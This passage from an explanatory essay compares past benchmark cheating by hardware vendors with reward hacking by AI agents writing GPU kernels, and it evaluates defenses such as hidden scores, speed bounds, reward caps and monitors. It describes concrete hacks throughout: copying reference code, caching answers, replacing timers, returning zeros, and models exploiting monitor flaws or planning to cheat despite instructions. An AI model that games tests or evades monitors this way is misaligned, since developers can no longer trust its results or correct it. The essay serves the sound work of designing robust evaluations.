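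One compromise is to let the system work from the quick score and use a slower, hidden one to decide what to keep. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried this with a program that rewrote its own research agent and produced 100 versions in eight days. Each version saw public scores while working on tasks, but the program adopted it only if its solutions did better on private data. On kernel problems that had played no part in the selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years hacked 39% of the time.

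This is encouraging, but hidden scores may not fully explain it. The later agents were also more capable, and Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models tend to hack less. A rate of 32% is also not low for code that someone plans to use.

### Fixed conditions and physical limits

Lin and colleagues set the conditions their benchmark runs under, whereas phone reviewers had to work them out. They lock the chip at 1,500 MHz, empty a cache before every timed run and run each submission in a separate process. They also copy the inputs to a new place in memory, which makes a saved answer harder to reuse because the input's address keeps changing. Finally, they check that nobody has replaced the timing functions.

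These precautions rule out some good engineering. To stop code from hiding work, Lin and colleagues ban using several work queues at once, although real programs do this to overlap tasks. Their memory management can also disadvantage some kernels on problems that fill more than half of the chip's memory. They accept both drawbacks for now.

They have another check that the benchmark owners in the earlier cases lacked. For each problem, they calculate the shortest possible running time from the amount of arithmetic, the amount of data and the chip's top speeds, so any faster result must come from either a trick or a mistake in the calculation.

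ReLU shows how powerful this can be. The test array held about 1.6 billion 4-byte numbers, or 6.4 gigabytes. A kernel that does the full computation has to read all of that and write as much again, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on Zhang and colleagues' chip, which moves 4.8 terabytes a second. Such a kernel could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second, but PyTorch does the same reading and writing, so it should need only a few milliseconds.

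A limit like this catches only absurd claims. If cheating raises a kernel's measured speed from 1.1 to 1.3 times PyTorch's, the result will usually still be within what the hardware can do. SPEC had the same difficulty with xalancbmk, whose inflated result looked ordinary.

### Patches, new problems and disclosure

Futuremark had to persuade users to install each patched version of 3DMark03, but when an AI developer repairs a test, the new version applies to every later attempt.

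The repairs can be crude. *Kevin* (2025) reports that a model being trained to write kernels sometimes copied the PyTorch code, which earned the reward for a correct answer at normal speed, or wrote a broken kernel that fell back on PyTorch when it failed. The fix was to give zero reward to any kernel containing certain words, including "try", "except" and "pass". These are ordinary Python keywords, so the rule also penalizes honest code that uses them. Like Futuremark's patches, it blocks only tricks that someone has already seen.

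Sometimes a flawed problem has to be removed from a benchmark, as matrix300 was. In three KernelBench problems, the steps cancel out and the answer is always zero. A model can skip the steps, return zeros and record a speed-up of 30 to 200 times. Testing on hidden inputs doesn't catch this, because zero is correct for all of them. Zhang and colleagues dropped the three problems, which have the same flaw as the 1980s benchmarks that computed things nobody needed. Dropping problems from a public benchmark means new scores can't be compared with older ones, but it does little harm in training, where nobody needs that comparison.

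Disclosure rules carry over too. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times because their code saved its first answer and returned it on every later run. Saving answers can be useful in real software, so the researchers allowed it but required agents to report the speed with and without saved results, much as SPEC requires a base result and allows a peak one. Reporting both numbers helps a human reader, but a training procedure needs a single reward, so the developer still has to choose which number to use.

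### Caps and penalties

Telling a model not to cheat is easy but unreliable. When METR added that instruction to one task, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. OnePlus promised to stop boosting benchmarks but kept the promise for only about five months. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system that gives its agents instructions not to cheat but doesn't rely on them for enforcement.

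Penalties need a chance of detection, as they do in court. Suppose an honest kernel matches PyTorch's speed, a fake one appears 374 times as fast, and a fake that the checks catch earns nothing. Cheating then pays on average unless

chance of being caught > 1 − (honest reward ÷ faked reward)

The checks have to catch 99.7% of fakes with the plain ratio, but only 45% with Tehrani and colleagues' reward, which gives the honest kernel 0.55 and the fake 1. Training algorithms usually rescale rewards, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that capping the reward can make up for imperfect checks. Courts could not cap a vendor's gain from a false score in this way.

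Capping the speed reward also removes the incentive to find legitimate speed-ups above the cap. Zhang and colleagues found a legitimate GPT-5.5 kernel, for an operation called GELU, that ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch's. AMDKernelVault's speed reward stops rising at 4 times, so a model trained on it would earn nothing extra for going faster than that. The cap may be acceptable, since typical speed-ups in AMDKernelVault were well below it.

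Mistaken penalties are the other drawback. *Steering RL Training*, which compared ways of preventing reward hacking, found that penalizing suspect attempts worked better than screening them out of the training data. But when the monitor was less accurate, penalties damaged the model's coding ability more than screening did. Some models also learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. *CUDA-L1* (2025) calls its checking model only after a sudden jump in reward, which limits the number of judgments but misses small, steady cheats. When it does call the checking model, it supplies similar hacks from a database.

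METR worries that penalizing a model for cheating teaches it to cheat where the monitor can't detect it. It prefers to use a detected hack to repair the scoring code and leave the model unpunished. The vendors' history gives some support to this worry. ATI was caught in 2001 with drivers that recognized Quake III by name, and by 2004 its drivers used a filtering shortcut that switched itself off during the standard inspection.

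According to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The developers may have solved much of the problem, but METR said in 2025 that if blatant cheating stopped, it would want to look harder for subtle cheating.

### Do companies' choices predict anything about training?

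A skeptic could say that the comparison with vendors is only an analogy. Engineers at ATI or Samsung understood what buyers wanted, weighed the risk of being caught and made a decision. Training instead makes whatever scored well more likely, whether or not any company ever cheated on a benchmark. The vendor cases are also a biased sample, because they include only tricks that somebody discovered. Developers can study AI systems directly, so they may not need the history.

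The vendors' record can't show how often a model will cheat, and training has no direct equivalent of fines and bad publicity.

Most of the useful lessons are about tests and apply whoever takes them. A benchmark with a fixed camera path doesn't reveal whether a graphics driver draws the whole sky or only the part in view. A kernel test that uses only positive numbers will pass a program that returns its input unchanged instead of computing ReLU. Any process that searches hard for a higher score may find such a gap, whether in an engineering department or a training run. Defenses that depend on the test, such as hidden inputs and timing other programs, therefore carry over better than those that depend on the cheater's fear of consequences.

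Lin and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much cheating by AI agents the vendor cases would help a developer anticipate. Of the submissions Lin and colleagues rejected, 55% used reduced precision or saved answers, which Futuremark and SPEC had already written rules against. Another 40% replaced the timer or hid work from it, and a developer who had studied only the vendors would probably not have been looking for either. These figures come from one set of agents at one company, and the proportions will change as developers close the easiest loopholes.
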